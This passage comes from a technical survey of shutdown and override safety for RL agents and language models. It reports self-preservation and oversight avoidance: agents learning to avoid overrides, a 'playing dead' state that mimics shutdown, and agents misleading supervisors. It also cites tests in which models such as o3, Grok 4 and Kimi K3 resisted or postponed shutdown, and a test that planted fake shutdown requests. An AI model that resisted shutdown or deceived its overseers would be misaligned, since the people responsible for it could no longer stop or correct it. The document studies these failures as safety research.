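The unprimed symbols belong to the old task and the primed ones to the new task. The weights c_R and c_T add up to 1. W is the earth mover's distance, the smallest total movement needed to turn one set of probabilities into the other, where each movement counts as the amount of probability moved times the distance d between the two states. The definition is recursive because the similarity of two states depends on the similarity of the states that follow. It still has exactly one solution because c_T is less than 1, so later differences count for less and less.

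The distance between two tasks is the largest distance from any state in either task to its closest counterpart in the other. If the delivery robot earns 0.9 instead of 1 for its box in the new setting, and both weights are 0.5, the two tasks are 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05 apart.

### The stability theorem

Suppose a task is (N, ε)-safe. Gunter and colleagues prove that there is some δ between 0 and 1 for which a second task is (N + 1, ε/2)-safe if it meets two conditions:

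- its distance from the first task is less than δ;
- its safe states are isolated, meaning that every other state is more than √δ away from every safe state.

The guarantee for the second task is slightly weaker because it allows agents one more step to shut down and covers only those within ε/2 of optimal. A smaller δ can make both losses as small as one likes.

The proof first merges all states at distance 0 from each other, which doesn't change how long agents take to shut down. If δ is less than half the smallest distance between the remaining states, each state in the second task has exactly one counterpart in the first. Isolation keeps the safe states from matching anything else. The transition probabilities of matching states are then almost equal, and a small enough difference adds at most one step to the average time before shutdown.

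This theorem is in some tension with the claim that the treatment of overrides no longer matters after training. It covers policies that are nearly optimal for a task in which an override ends the run, and an agent trained with overrides treated differently may not have such a policy.

In the two-state problem, suppose Q-learning on a log of executed actions has produced an agent that always goes through s2, where the supervisor overrides it on half its visits. Engineers then model each override as an ending with a payoff of 0. The agent reaches this ending after three steps on average, so it doesn't avoid overrides. But from s1 its policy is worth only 1.43 in the model, while staying in s1 is worth 1.8, so the theorem doesn't cover this agent unless ε is above 0.37. The theorem does cover an agent that stays in s1 forever and never reaches the ending, so the task isn't (N, ε)-safe for any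 N.

If the engineers choose a payoff of 2 instead, the same agent is optimal, and the task counts as safe for ε = 0.1. They have to decide what an ending is worth, just as designers do in training. This problem doesn't arise for a fixed policy, because its behaviour doesn't depend on the payoff written into the model afterwards.

### Playing dead

The isolation condition excludes states that look almost exactly like shutdown but aren't. Gunter and colleagues show with a counterexample that the theorem fails without it.

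Applied to the delivery robot, their construction works as follows. After delivering its box, the robot no longer goes to the "off" state but to a lookalike. Most actions there do nothing and earn nothing, as if the robot were off. One action earns a tiny reward p and, with probability p, returns the robot to work with a new box. The distance between the lookalike and the real "off" state is at most

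```
p / (1 − γ + γp)
```

With γ = 0.5 and p = 0.004, that is less than 0.008, so the new task is very close to the old one. But a robot that keeps choosing the waking action never reaches the real "off" state. It goes back to work after 250 steps on average, delivers its box, and plays dead again. Someone who watched it for ten steps after it stopped would see nothing unusual 96% of the time.

Gunter and colleagues call this state "deceptive hibernation" and compare it to digital organisms that played dead in evolution experiments. In the construction, however, no action leads to a real shutdown any more, so the robot chooses only whether to wake up, not between a fake shutdown and a real one. In the example, waking is worth about 0.012, so a robot that is only close to optimal might never wake up.

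Isolation is most likely to fail for states that differ from shutdown only rarely or after a long delay. Testers are also most likely to overlook those states.

### A fixed policy, such as a language model

The second theorem doesn't assume a reward function or a near-optimal agent. Gunter and colleagues designed it with language models in mind. The state combines the model's embedding of the text so far (a list of numbers computed by one of its layers) with facts about the world that the model can't observe. The actions are the tokens, or word fragments, that the model can produce. Safety is now the probability that a run ever reaches a safe state.

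In a new setting, the prompts may have slightly different wording, which moves the embeddings, and the world may respond differently to what the model writes. The theorem combines both kinds of change into one number:

```
size of change = ½ × (number of states) × b × (total movement of the embeddings)
                 + (total change in the transition probabilities)
```

Here b is a limit on how fast the model's output probabilities change as an embedding moves. For small enough changes, the probability of reaching a safe state falls by less than B times the size of the change, where

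```
B = 1/(1 − λ) × (1 + 1/(1 − λ)) × (number of safe states)
```

The quantity λ reflects how long the agent tends to stay in states from which it could still reach shutdown. With a single safe state, B is 110 if the agent shuts down with probability 0.1 at every step (λ = 0.9), and 10,100 if that probability is 0.01. The guarantee is therefore much stronger for agents that stop quickly.

Engineers can estimate the starting probability by running the model many times in a sandbox. To apply the first theorem, they would have to calculate bisimulation distances, and doubling the number of states in both tasks can make that take more than 32 times as much computation.

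However, Gunter and colleagues warn that the changes that either theorem permits may be too small to be useful. Suppose a model has 1,000 states, b is 1, and each embedding moves by only 0.001. The total movement is 1, so the size of the change is 500. Since B is always at least 2, the theorem then allows the probability of shutdown to fall by more than 1, which is no restriction.

This is harder with more capable models, which are better at telling a test from real use. Their embeddings are further apart in the two settings, which weakens the guarantee. Engineers can at least measure this distance directly.

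Both theorems concern changes to the agent's environment. An attacker might instead change the agent itself, and Nayebi proves that no general procedure can decide whether a modified agent will ever violate corrigibility. Auditors can, however, efficiently decide whether it will do so within a limited number of steps.

### Stopping eventually and stopping when asked

The safe-state model requires only that the agent reach shutdown, which is a weak requirement. Gunter and colleagues point out that any task can be made to meet it by giving every action a 1/N chance of switching the agent off. The agent then shuts down after at most N steps on average, whatever it is trying to do. If N is a million, this barely changes the task and provides almost no protection.

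The most important caveat is that an agent can resist shutdown first and shut down later. A robot that barricades itself in the storeroom for an hour and then switches off has reached a safe state, but it may already have done all the harm people wanted to prevent by stopping it. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) describe a similar delay in *ShutdownMod*. A language model, Kimi K3, confirmed that a shutdown request was genuine but postponed shutting down because it hadn't submitted its finished work.

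For a stronger standard, Gunter and colleagues refer readers to *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), which defines a property called shutdown instructability. In the paper's model, the agent acts, a person may ask it to shut down, and the agent acts again. The running example is a chatbot trained to keep people talking. It can steer the conversation so that the user doesn't ask it to stop, or open a new window and carry on after she asks.

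Write H = 0 for a shutdown request, S = 0 for an actual shutdown, and U for the value of the outcome to the person, where 0 is neutral. U₀ is the value if the agent shuts down. The three conditions are:

```
Obedience:  P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1
Vigilance:  H = 0 whenever E[U | what she knows] < E[U₀ | what she knows]
Caution:    E[U₀] ≥ 0
```

The "do" in the first condition means someone imposes the request from outside, whether or not the person would have made it. The agent therefore has to obey even requests that its own behaviour makes unlikely. Otherwise, a chatbot that charmed every user into staying could meet the condition even if it would ignore a request to stop.

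Vigilance means the person asks for a shutdown whenever letting the agent continue would be worse for her on average. The averages depend on how the agent actually behaves, so the agent fails this condition if it misleads her into trusting it when she shouldn't. Vigilance allows her to ask for a shutdown more often than necessary.

An agent could still make itself so indispensable that a sensible person would never switch it off, for example by taking over a power grid so that stopping it would cause a blackout. Caution rules this out by requiring the agent to ensure that shutting it down doesn't leave people worse off than the neutral level.

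Carey and Everitt prove that an agent meeting all three conditions is beneficial on average. When continuing would be worse than stopping, the person asks the agent to stop, and it does. In all other cases, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The result is therefore at least as good as always shutting down, which the caution condition guarantees is worth at least 0.

The two standards differ on several kinds of behaviour:

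| Behaviour of an agent that later shuts down | Acceptable in the safe-state model? | Shutdown instructable? |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps working for an hour after a request | Yes | No (obedience) |
| Misleads people so that they don't stop it when they should | Yes | No (vigilance) |
| Makes its own shutdown cause a blackout | Only if engineers count that shutdown as safe | No (caution) |
| Manipulates people about other things while doing enough good to compensate | Yes | Yes |

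Carey and Everitt acknowledge the gap in the last row. An agent might cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power. A vigilant person would let it continue, because the overall result is good for her.

They also compare shutdown instructability with a weaker standard, shutdown alignment, under which an agent must shut down when that is better for the person but need not obey her. A chatbot could meet this standard by confusing its user into asking for the opposite of what she wants and then doing the opposite of what she asks. It would shut down at the right times, but if her wishes changed and she wanted it to obey, it would still do the opposite of what she asked. Obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a guarantee that the agent won't obstruct her even if her wishes change, as long as the change doesn't make her less vigilant.

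Nayebi proves that an agent can defer to people and keep its off switch working but still leave them worse off on average, because they may approve harmful actions. He then uses Carey and Everitt's result to show that agents with his ranked rewards are beneficial on average if the human is vigilant and shutdown itself does no harm.

Shutdown instructability is much harder to guarantee than eventual shutdown. It requires constant supervision and a person who always asks for shutdown when she should. The definitions of vigilance and caution also refer to what is actually good for her. Carey and Everitt note that if designers could specify this exactly, they could have the agent pursue it directly and would need instructions much less. They suggest approximations, such as AI advisers that debate a plan's merits before a person approves it, and penalties for irreversible side effects.

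### Taking back control of a drone

Both standards are about agents that stop. But after a temporary override, the agent regains control, and its later behaviour also affects safety. Conrad and colleagues call this return of control "handback", and their simulated drone shows how it can go wrong.

The drone has to cross a flat area 20 metres wide among ten other aircraft. It observes at most the three nearest aircraft within range, and its information about them is noisy and often out of date. It can see where its destination is for half a second, and then not for the next four seconds. It therefore needs a memory. A policy without one reached its destination in about 10% of flights, even with only three other aircraft. The researchers gave the main policy a type of memory called an LSTM and trained it with PPO.

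A pilot, an automatic collision-avoidance system or an attacker might take over such a drone, or it might lose its radio link. Conrad and colleagues simulated these situations with several kinds of supervisor. One followed simple rules based on the drone's own observations, one used the true positions of all aircraft, and one steered away from the nearest aircraft. Another steered towards other aircraft and away from the destination, but avoided an immediate crash. The last, which was not used in training, flew straight ahead.

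During overrides in training, the drone's network kept proposing actions, but the drone executed the supervisor's actions instead, so the training rule didn't directly reinforce or discourage the network's proposals. The overrides also came at random times, so the drone couldn't learn to avoid them by flying differently. Any trouble after the supervisor returns control is therefore hard to attribute to a learned tendency to resist the supervisor.

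To measure the effect, the researchers flew each test twice with the same starting conditions and random numbers, once with an override and once without. They left out pairs with a crash during the override or within 15 steps of handback, so that the results wouldn't reflect a supervisor who had handed back a drone already about to crash. They counted a lost success whenever the drone arrived without the override but failed with it.

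The main experiment used overrides of 10 or 20 steps. With the hostile supervisor, 25% of the pairs were lost successes after 10 steps and 30% after 20. With supervisors that flew straight ahead or followed simple rules, the share was 18–20% after 10 steps and 23% after 20. The supervisor that knew all the true positions did the least harm, but even a helpful override sometimes caused a flight to fail.

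A further experiment varied how the overridden time was divided up:

| Overrides in one flight | Total steps | Lost successes |
|---|---|---|
| Four of 5 steps | 20 | about 30% |
| Two of 10 steps | 20 | 37% |
| Three of 10 steps | 30 | about 35% |
| One of 20 steps | 20 | 48% |

The length of the longest unbroken override seems to matter more than the total length of all overrides. A single 20-step override did more harm here than in the main experiment, so these rates can only be compared with each other.

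### What happens to the memory

Conrad and colleagues used linear probes to measure what an override leaves in the drone's memory. These probes are simple formulas that estimate a quantity, such as the drone's position, from the memory. A score of 1 means a perfect estimate.

In uninterrupted flights, the probes read the drone's current position with a score of 0.80 to 0.86 and the distance to the nearest aircraft with a score of 0.72. They also recovered the values of both from ten steps earlier, with scores of 0.72 to 0.84. Scores fell after an override, with the largest and most consistent losses for past events and the drone's next action. New observations help the drone determine its current position but don't restore information about what it observed earlier.

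Flights in which the memory lost more readable information also went worse. When the researchers sorted the flights into four groups by the size of this loss, lost successes rose from 39% in the group with the smallest loss to 54% in the group with the largest. The pattern remained after they adjusted for how far the override had moved the drone, its heading error and its distance from the nearest aircraft.

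That is only a correlation, so they also ran a transplant experiment. They replaced the memory of a drone that nobody had overridden with the memory from the matching overridden flight. The drone's position, speed and current observation stayed the same, but its collision rate rose by 4.6%. The override therefore causes some harm through the memory alone, and the rest through its effect on the flight path.

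The two effects also sustain each other, because a drone with an altered memory steers differently and so sees different things, which alter its memory further. When the researchers fed the overridden and uninterrupted drones identical observations after handback, the difference between their memories shrank much more than it did in real flights.

### Networks that know about the override

The three redesigned networks receive two extra inputs: the action that the policy proposed on the previous step, and a flag showing whether a supervisor replaced it. The networks differ in where this information enters:

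- The dual-feature network processes the extra inputs separately from the observations, and then stores both in one memory.
- The dual-memory network keeps two memories and combines them only when it chooses an action.
- The gated network uses the extra inputs to strengthen, weaken or shift parts of the observation before they reach the memory.

All three retained more readable information than the standard network and did at least about as well in uninterrupted flights:

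| Test | Standard network | Redesigned networks |
|---|---|---|
| Collisions after scheduled overrides | 15% | 4–6% |
| Lost successes after scheduled overrides | 23% | 7–14% |
| Lost successes when overrides became likelier as aircraft came closer | 47% | 24–38% |
| Lost successes with a human pilot | 65% | 21–25% |

The 74% reduction in collisions mentioned earlier is the best result for scheduled overrides. The largest reduction in mission failures caused by those overrides was 69%. The dual-memory network was the weakest of the three. It did little better than the standard network when a supervisor always stepped in as soon as another aircraft came within two metres. Its rate of lost successes was then about 47%, compared with 24% for the dual-feature network.

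The simulation covers flight in only two dimensions, and the human test involved one pilot and 40 flights per network. Conrad and colleagues caution that a low probe score doesn't prove that information is gone, because the network may have stored it in a form that a linear formula can't recover. The transplant result doesn't depend on the probes, so it is the best evidence that memory matters.

### Why ending the run hides the failure

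If engineers model each override as the end of a run, the drone reaches a safe state as soon as the pilot takes over. It counts as safe even if it flies into another aircraft five seconds after she gives control back, because that collision belongs to the next run.

They could also examine the next run, but they would need to record the drone's memory at the start as well as the positions of the aircraft. In the transplant experiment, two drones in identical positions behaved differently when their memories differed. If they record only positions, they can't distinguish a run after handback from any other run that starts from those positions.

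Gunter and colleagues already handle this by counting an agent's memory as part of its state. The new run then starts with both the drone's position and its altered memory, and the model can describe what happens next. But the engineers can no longer analyse the runs separately. They need to know what the supervisor did and for how long, because that determines the memory with which the next run starts.

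Engineers also have to test from handbacks, because the overall probability of a safe ending in the second theorem is an average over starting states. Suppose the safe states are safe landings, and a drone lands safely in 90% of flights that start at take-off and 70% of flights that start at a handback. If half of all flights start at each, the overall probability is 80%, but engineers who test only from take-off will expect 90%.

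Another option is to erase the agent's memory at handback, so that each new run starts afresh and the simple model describes the drone correctly. When Conrad and colleagues tried this with the standard network, the collision rate after handback rose. Erasing the memory also removed useful information from before the override. For example, the drone might not see its destination again for up to four seconds, during which it flies six metres. Hiding the drone's observations during the override, or freezing them at their last values, didn't reliably help either.

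Gunter and colleagues' claim holds for a fixed policy without a memory, which responds only to its present situation. For a policy with a memory, ending the run at an override leaves out some of the override's effects. The redesigned networks did better because they recorded that someone else had been flying. Designers also have to log this distinction between proposed and executed actions during training.

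## Whether the results reach neural networks and language models

Langlois and Everitt state three assumptions behind the proof that Q-learning ignores overrides: the learner keeps a separate value for every action in every state, takes each of those actions infinitely often, and updates each value using the best action in the next state. A language model trained with reinforcement learning normally meets none of them.

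A table stores each value separately, but a neural network computes all its values from the same weights, so correcting a value in one state also changes the values in states that look similar. In the two-state problem, action b is worth 1.9 in s1 and 1 in s2, where the supervisor forces it. Suppose a network has to give b the same value in both states. It learns an average of 1.9 and 1, which moves towards 1 as the supervisor forces b more often. The overrides then influence what the agent does in s1, even though it still uses Q-learning on a log of executed actions. In this problem, the lower value for b sends the agent towards s2, but in another task the error could send it away from the state where the supervisor intervenes.

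Such a learner also cannot try every possible text, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10⁴⁷ different texts of only ten tokens.

Whether the results apply to language models probably depends most on the update rule. Developers usually train language models with policy-gradient methods such as PPO and GRPO, which never take a maximum over the actions available in the next state. Langlois and Everitt's convergence proofs don't cover these methods.

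### What a policy gradient does with a forced action

A policy-gradient method makes an action more likely if what followed was good and less likely if it was bad. For each step t of a run, it moves the policy's parameters in the direction

```
G_t × ∇ log π(a_t | s_t)
```

G_t is the return from step t onwards, and ∇ log π(a_t | s_t) is the direction that makes the logged action more likely. Most methods first subtract a baseline from G_t, such as the average return from that state. The difference is called the advantage.

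Take the start of a run in the two-state problem. The agent chooses a in s1 and arrives in s2, where the supervisor forces b. Leaving out discounting between the terms, the designers can handle the forced step in three ways:

```
credited:  G₀ ∇ log π(a | s1)  +      G₁ ∇ log π(b | s2)
masked:    G₀ ∇ log π(a | s1)  +      0
weighted:  G₀ ∇ log π(a | s1)  +  w × G₁ ∇ log π(b | s2)
```

Crediting treats a forced b as the agent's own choice. Suppose the agent chooses action a half the time in s1 and almost always in s2, and the supervisor forces b on half the agent's visits to s2. The return after a forced b is 0.86, so without a baseline the update makes b more likely. If the baseline is the average return from s2, which is 1.36, the advantage is −0.5 and the update makes b less likely. The proof that a baseline reduces noise without changing the average update requires the agent to draw its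 actions from its own policy, but here the supervisor chose b.

Masking sets the forced step's term to 0, so the learner doesn't update on an action it didn't choose.

Ma, Pu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Soft Actor-Critic with LLM-Based Action-Level Guidance for Continuous Control*, derive the weight w. Like Orseau and Armstrong, they describe the executed behaviour as a mixture. The intervention policy acts with probability g(s), and the agent's own policy acts the rest of the time. The gradient of the mixture gives

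```
w = (1 − g(s)) π(a | s)  /  [ g(s) π_INT(a | s) + (1 − g(s)) π(a | s) ]
```

The weight w is the probability that the logged action was the agent's own choice. If the agent would choose b in s2 one time in ten and g is 0.5, a logged b gets a weight of 0.05/0.55, or about 0.09. If the supervisor always or never steps in at a state, w is 0 or 1 there, and weighting is the same as masking.

Ma and colleagues note that because the policy learns nothing from the forced steps, it can remain unreliable in the states where people intervene most. A common remedy is to also train it to imitate the forced actions.

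### Why masking doesn't remove the incentive

All three versions share the same first term. G₀ covers everything that happened after the agent chose a in s1, including the forced action and its reward of 0. Masking takes the forced step out of the update but leaves its consequences in the return that earlier steps receive. For the same agent, the average returns are:

| | After a in s1 | After b in s1 |
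|---|---|---|
| No overrides | 1.98 | 1.86 |
| Overrides on half the visits to s2, forced steps masked | 1.68 | 1.76 |

The learner moves towards a without overrides, but with them it moves towards b and learns to avoid s2. This is the adversarial state incentive, and masking doesn't affect it.

If overrides depend only on the state, the weighted update is the exact gradient of the reward the agent collects under those overrides, and masking gives the same update on average. A learner that follows this gradient is maximising that reward, which in this problem means avoiding overrides.

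The incentive to mislead a supervisor is less direct. If she inspects the whole policy before deciding whether to step in, g also depends on the policy's parameters, so the exact gradient has an extra term for how changing the policy changes the chance of an override. The learner can't calculate this term from its log, and Ma and colleagues leave it out because they hold g fixed. In Simulation-Oversight, a learner that masks forced steps should therefore exploit the flaw in both places and retreat to the simulation, as Empirical Sarsa does, rather than learn to behave well only under inspection. This is a prediction, not an experimental result, and a network that shares weights between the simulated and the real task might behave differently.

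Designers can also build a restriction into the policy. In *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025), the learner excludes forbidden actions before sampling from the rest, and calculates its gradient from the rescaled probabilities. Every executed action then comes from the policy that the learner is updating, so the learner credits it correctly. But the returns still come from the restricted task, so the agent still has an incentive to favor states with fewer restrictions.

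To make the learner ignore overrides, the designers have to correct G₀ too. One way is to multiply each later reward by how much more likely the actions leading to it were under the agent's own policy than under the policy with overrides. In s2, a freely chosen a gets a weight of 2 and a forced b gets almost 0, so the average reward there is 1 again. However, the weights multiply over a run, so one that passes through s2 ten times without an override gets a weight of 1,024. Only one in 1,024 runs that pass through s2 ten times avoids every override, so the updates become very noisy.

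Designers can also cut the run at each override and bootstrap from an estimate of s2's value trained only on visits without an override. If the overrides depend only on the state, this restores the value s2 would have without them. Like Q-learning, both corrections fail if the supervisor steps in on every visit.

### What experiments have tested

No published experiment from 2025 or 2026 appears to train a policy with PPO, GRPO or a similar method under overrides, vary how the forced steps enter the update, and measure whether the policy learns to avoid the overrides. Research on safety shields, which automatically block dangerous actions, may contain relevant results. Leike and colleagues' older A2C agent, which used a policy gradient, learned to press the button in Off-Switch, which fits the derivation. Conrad and colleagues trained their drone with PPO, but it could not avoid its randomly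 timed overrides.

Ma and colleagues' experiments don't settle whether the results apply to neural networks. In their system, a language model reviews an agent's recent behaviour and corrects its actions during training. The agent learns with soft actor-critic, which trains a value network from a replay buffer. In their proofs, the next action in the value update comes from the mixture of agent and supervisor, as in ordinary Sarsa, but in the loss function they implement, it comes from the agent's own policy, as in Safe Sarsa. An agent trained with the first update should avoid overrides that reduce its reward, and one trained with the second should ignore them, but the experiments measured only reward and speed of learning.

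*The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) studies agents trained to avoid emergency stops. A stop ends the run with a reward of −1, and every other step gives 0. In one task, a supervisor stops a simulated lander if it descends too fast near the ground. A lander trained with RLIF, the method that penalises takeovers, learned to avoid being stopped by staying away from the ground, so it never landed.

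Pronovost and colleagues explain this by how much information the stops give about the best policy. If the supervisor stops every departure from the best policy, only that policy avoids all stops, but if she stops only one bad action in one state, many useless policies avoid being stopped too. Their method adds a penalty for departing from an earlier, partly competent policy, and the agent trained with it learned to land. They used a form of Q-learning, so the experiment shows that neural networks can learn to avoid stops but provides little evidence about policy gradients.

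A helpful override causes the opposite problem. *Hierarchical Advantage Weighting for Online RL Fine-Tuning of VLAs* (2026) deals with robots that learn from whether an entire episode succeeded. If a person rescues the robot and the episode then succeeds, crediting every step reinforces the mistakes that made the rescue necessary. The method therefore uses the outcome to judge only the steps the robot takes after the person hands back control. This keeps the override from affecting how earlier steps are judged, but the robot also learns nothing about those steps from the outcome.

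### Runs that a limit cuts short

Developers who train language models routinely cut runs short with length limits, timeouts and caps on tool calls. Like the designers of the warehouse robot, they have to choose how to record the ending.

The simplest way to handle a run that hits the length limit is to score it as a failure. *DAPO* (2025), a report on an open training system, by default penalizes answers that exceed the limit, but warns that this can punish sound reasoning just for being long. *Part I: Tricks or Traps?* (2025) makes the same point about reasoning cut off just before the answer. In shutdown terms, the cutoff is a termination with a low payoff, and the model learns to finish before the limit.

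The *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025) gives an example in which a limit of about 8,000 tokens cut off roughly 40% of the model's answers at the start of training. Accuracy rose over the first 100 steps, mainly because more answers finished in time. Among the finished answers, accuracy fell sharply. Part of that fall could have come from the model finishing answers to harder problems, but the fall suggests that the model was learning to finish in time more than to answer correctly.

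The alternative is to mask the run. What that does depends on how the training method calculates advantages. GRPO, or group relative policy optimisation, samples several answers to the same prompt and subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score. (Most versions also divide by the spread of the scores.) It has no estimate of what a half-finished answer is worth, so it can't bootstrap. Suppose a group has two correct answers, which score 1, and two that hit the limit, which score 0:

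| Treatment of cut-off answers | Advantage of each correct answer | Advantage of each cut-off answer |
|---|---|---|
| Score as failures | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Mask, but keep in the group average | +0.5 | 0 |
| Remove before averaging | 0 | 0 |

In the middle row, the model still learns to favour answers that finish, because the cut-off answers lower the average. *SynPlanResearch-R1* (2026) treats runs that exceed its limits this way. The Skywork team compared all three treatments and found that the accuracy of finished answers kept rising only when cut-off answers were removed before averaging. But in this example, removing them leaves the model with nothing to learn from. It can also introduce the bias of the icy ramp, because a line of reasoning that usually runs out of time looks as good as its few finished attempts.

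Results with masking vary accordingly. *DAPO* found that masking made training more stable and improved performance. *AceReason-Nemotron 1.1* (2025) found that it helped with a limit of 8,000 tokens, but penalising cut-off answers worked better at 32,000. *SWE-Master* (2026) masked software-engineering runs that exceeded limits on context, time or turns, as an earlier project, DeepSWE, had recommended, but rewards fell steadily until training collapsed. In the project described in *What Broke & Why* (2026), masking discarded most of the batch because many good answers were long, and the team fixed this by raising the limit.

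*DAPO* also proposes a penalty that grows as an answer approaches the limit:

```
0                                      if length ≤ L_max − L_cache
((L_max − L_cache) − length) / L_cache   if L_max − L_cache < length ≤ L_max
−1                                     if length > L_max
```

With a limit L_max of 20,000 tokens and a margin L_cache of 4,000, an 18,000-token answer loses 0.5. The model gets a smoother signal, but it still learns to finish early.

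Some systems don't treat a stop as the end of a run. *AgentMath* (2025) divides long runs into segments, puts unfinished runs back in a pool, and resumes them in a later round. The model is therefore not penalized for running out of a segment's budget, though a global limit still applies. *Truncated Proximal Policy Optimization* (2025) comes closest to bootstrapping. It updates the policy on incomplete answers but updates the value estimates only on complete ones, so those estimates are based on how answers ended.

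Training can also force text into a run without ending it. In *Your Models Have Thought Enough* (2025), the system interrupts a model's reasoning with a sentence telling it to stop thinking, followed by an answer. The forced words stay in the gradient as if the model had written them, on the grounds that they are few. That argument is incomplete, because an unlikely word has a larger gradient than a likely one. Treating the forced words as the model's own may still help here, because the designers want the model to stop sooner. *Training Multi-Image Vision Agents via End2End Reinforcement Learning* (2025) instead leaves all tool output out of the gradient, because the model didn't write it.

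*Long-MDR* (2026) comes closest to penalizing overrides. Its environment sometimes injects an instruction that forces a research agent to use a tool, and the agent earns a separate reward for a correct answer reached without that instruction. This reward encourages the agent to work without being told, but also to avoid whatever triggers the instruction.

These limits are automatic, and a model can usually respond to them only by working faster or writing less. It may learn from them that unfinished work earns no reward, but that would not show that it applies the lesson when a person asks it to stop.

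### Interrupted reasoning

A model can also handle an interruption badly without any incentive to avoid it. Wu, Miroyan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Large Reasoning Models Interruptible?*, interrupted open-weight models while they reasoned about mathematics and programming problems. They cut in at set points between 10% and 90% of the way through the reasoning the model would otherwise have done, and then did one of three things:

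- **They ended the reasoning and asked for an answer.** Accuracy was generally higher the later they cut in. After early interruptions on hard problems, models often went on reasoning inside the answer, which could become ten times its usual length.
- **They told the model to hurry.** On harder problems, some models gave up reasoning almost at once and answered wrongly. Accuracy fell by up to 30%.
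- **They corrected a detail of the problem.** Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the correction came late. Models often doubted that it was genuine and kept to the original problem.

A short note in the model's own voice, attributing the correction to the user, removed the last problem on two easier sets of mathematics questions but not on harder ones. The smallest model tested handled corrections worst, but larger models were also affected.

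The drone had similar trouble after control was handed back to it, and the experiment doesn't suggest resistance in either case. In a shutdown test, then, a model that keeps reasoning after someone tells it to stop may simply be bad at stopping. Wu and colleagues leave training on simulated interruptions to future work.

### Shutdown tests on language models

In *Incomplete tasks induce shutdown resistance in some frontier LLMs* (2026), Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a series of math problems and told them partway through that requesting the next problem would shut them down. Thorstad reports that o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4 resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4 still resisted in 67% of runs when the instruction added that it should comply even if this interrupted the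 task. The rate fell to 2% when Grok 4 was told that shutdown took priority over every other instruction.

Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2025), in *Self preservation or instruction ambiguity*, ran a similar test on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 1,000 runs per condition. They used a stricter measure, which counted anything except an immediate request for the next problem as non-compliance:

| Condition | Complied at once |
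|---|---|
| No advance instruction about shutdown | 7% |
| Told in advance to allow it | 84% |
| Told that it takes precedence over the task, and how to comply | 100% |
| The same, and told that a newer model will replace it | 100% |
| Shutdown requested only after the task is finished | 100% |

The last three conditions also produced full compliance from o3 and o4-mini, in 500 runs each. The clearer prompt changed two things at once, setting the priority and explaining what complying meant. In their own setup, Rajamanoharan and Nanda found that the original research group's clarified prompts worked less well than theirs.

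Biyani and colleagues tested seven newer models on a wider range of work: two sets of programming tasks, SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2, and SWE-chat, a collection of real developer conversations. Their test, ShutdownMod, inserts a shutdown request into a recorded session and measures whether the model complies in its next response. They ran 63,000 tests, with six kinds of request at varying points in each session. The model could check a signature to confirm that the request came from its operator. Models failed to comply in 0.8% of tests on SWE-bench, 3.6% on Terminal-Bench and 1.4% on SWE-chat.

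Without the signature check, most models complied less often. The table also shows how often each model obeyed a fake shutdown request that the researchers had hidden in a file or a query result:

| Model (Terminal-Bench 2) | Non-compliance with check | Non-compliance without check | Stopped for a fake request, without check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 11.7% | 47.5% | 0 of 32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 8.5% | 6.7% | 5 of 32 |
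| Kimi K3 | 3.9% | 29.1% | 5 of 32 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1.1% | 4.0% | 26 of 32 |
| Grok 4.6 | 0.4% | 7.3% | 15 of 32 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 0.3% | 3.7% | 12 of 32 |
| Fable 5 | 0.0% | 23.0% | 1 of 32 |

High compliance is not always good when the model doesn't check who is telling it to stop, because a model that stops for anyone is easy to sabotage. The two sets of runs also differed in how many points they sampled in each session, so the comparison isn't exact.

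The tests measure only what a model does after a shutdown request arrives. A model that had persuaded its operator never to send one would get a perfect score. Models may also recognise the tests. Two other language models, acting as judges, put the average probability that the programming benchmarks were evaluations at 0.92 or higher, even before the shutdown request appeared. For the developer conversations, the average was 0.43 before the request and 0.79 with it.

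### A drive to finish, or unclear instructions

Rajamanoharan and Nanda conclude that the models were trying to follow conflicting instructions. Nobody had told them whether the mathematics or the shutdown took priority, and Gemini often treated the shutdown notice as part of a puzzle in its written reasoning. It did so in 33% of the non-compliant runs without a warning and in 89% of those with one, which were fewer.

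The other reading is that training has given models a drive to finish tasks, and they resist shutdown because it would keep them from finishing. A commenter on the post argues that this is the reasoning people have long worried about, since being switched off prevents an agent from achieving almost any goal. Explicit instructions may outweigh that reasoning in one case without removing it. One of the researchers replies that a goal from the prompt is much less dangerous than one the model carries between contexts, because developers can state in the prompt that shutdown comes first. They disagree mainly about whether such instructions will keep working as models improve.

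The existing results don't separate the two readings well. Full compliance after the task is finished fits both, because by then there is no conflict and nothing left to finish. ShutdownMod provides some evidence for a drive to finish. In the developer conversations, 61% of non-compliant responses came after the model had confirmed the signature, so doubt about the sender can't explain them. The most common stated reason there, at 26%, was that the task came first. On SWE-bench, non-compliance rose from 0.3% near the start of sessions to 1.2% near the end, when models more often said they were almost done.

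Other results suggest confusion. On Terminal-Bench, 39% of non-compliant responses called the request suspicious. In the developer conversations, 18.5% agreed to stop but chose the action for postponing. A warning that the token budget was nearly used up produced the most non-compliance on SWE-bench, and Kimi K3 took it as a reason to hurry. A model that had learned to finish before a length limit would probably do this, but so would one that misread the request as a deadline.

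A model's stated reasons may not be its actual ones. The two explanations, unclear instructions and training that rewards finishing, can both be true, because a model rewarded for finishing will probably interpret an unclear instruction in a way that lets it finish.

Thorstad accepts that some models resist shutdown in some situations. He denies that the results of Schlatter and colleagues justify expecting resistance when an agent is about to cause a catastrophe, because theirs was a single study of a single task with nothing harmful at stake. He adds that Grok 4 accounted for most of the resistance, and that clearer instructions reduced or removed it. His point about Grok 4 holds only for runs with an instruction to comply, since o3 and GPT-5 also resisted in most runs without one. ShutdownMod partly answers the objection about a single task but supports his caution, because most models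 complied with nearly every verified request and none of the tests involved a catastrophe.

### Tracing the behaviour to training

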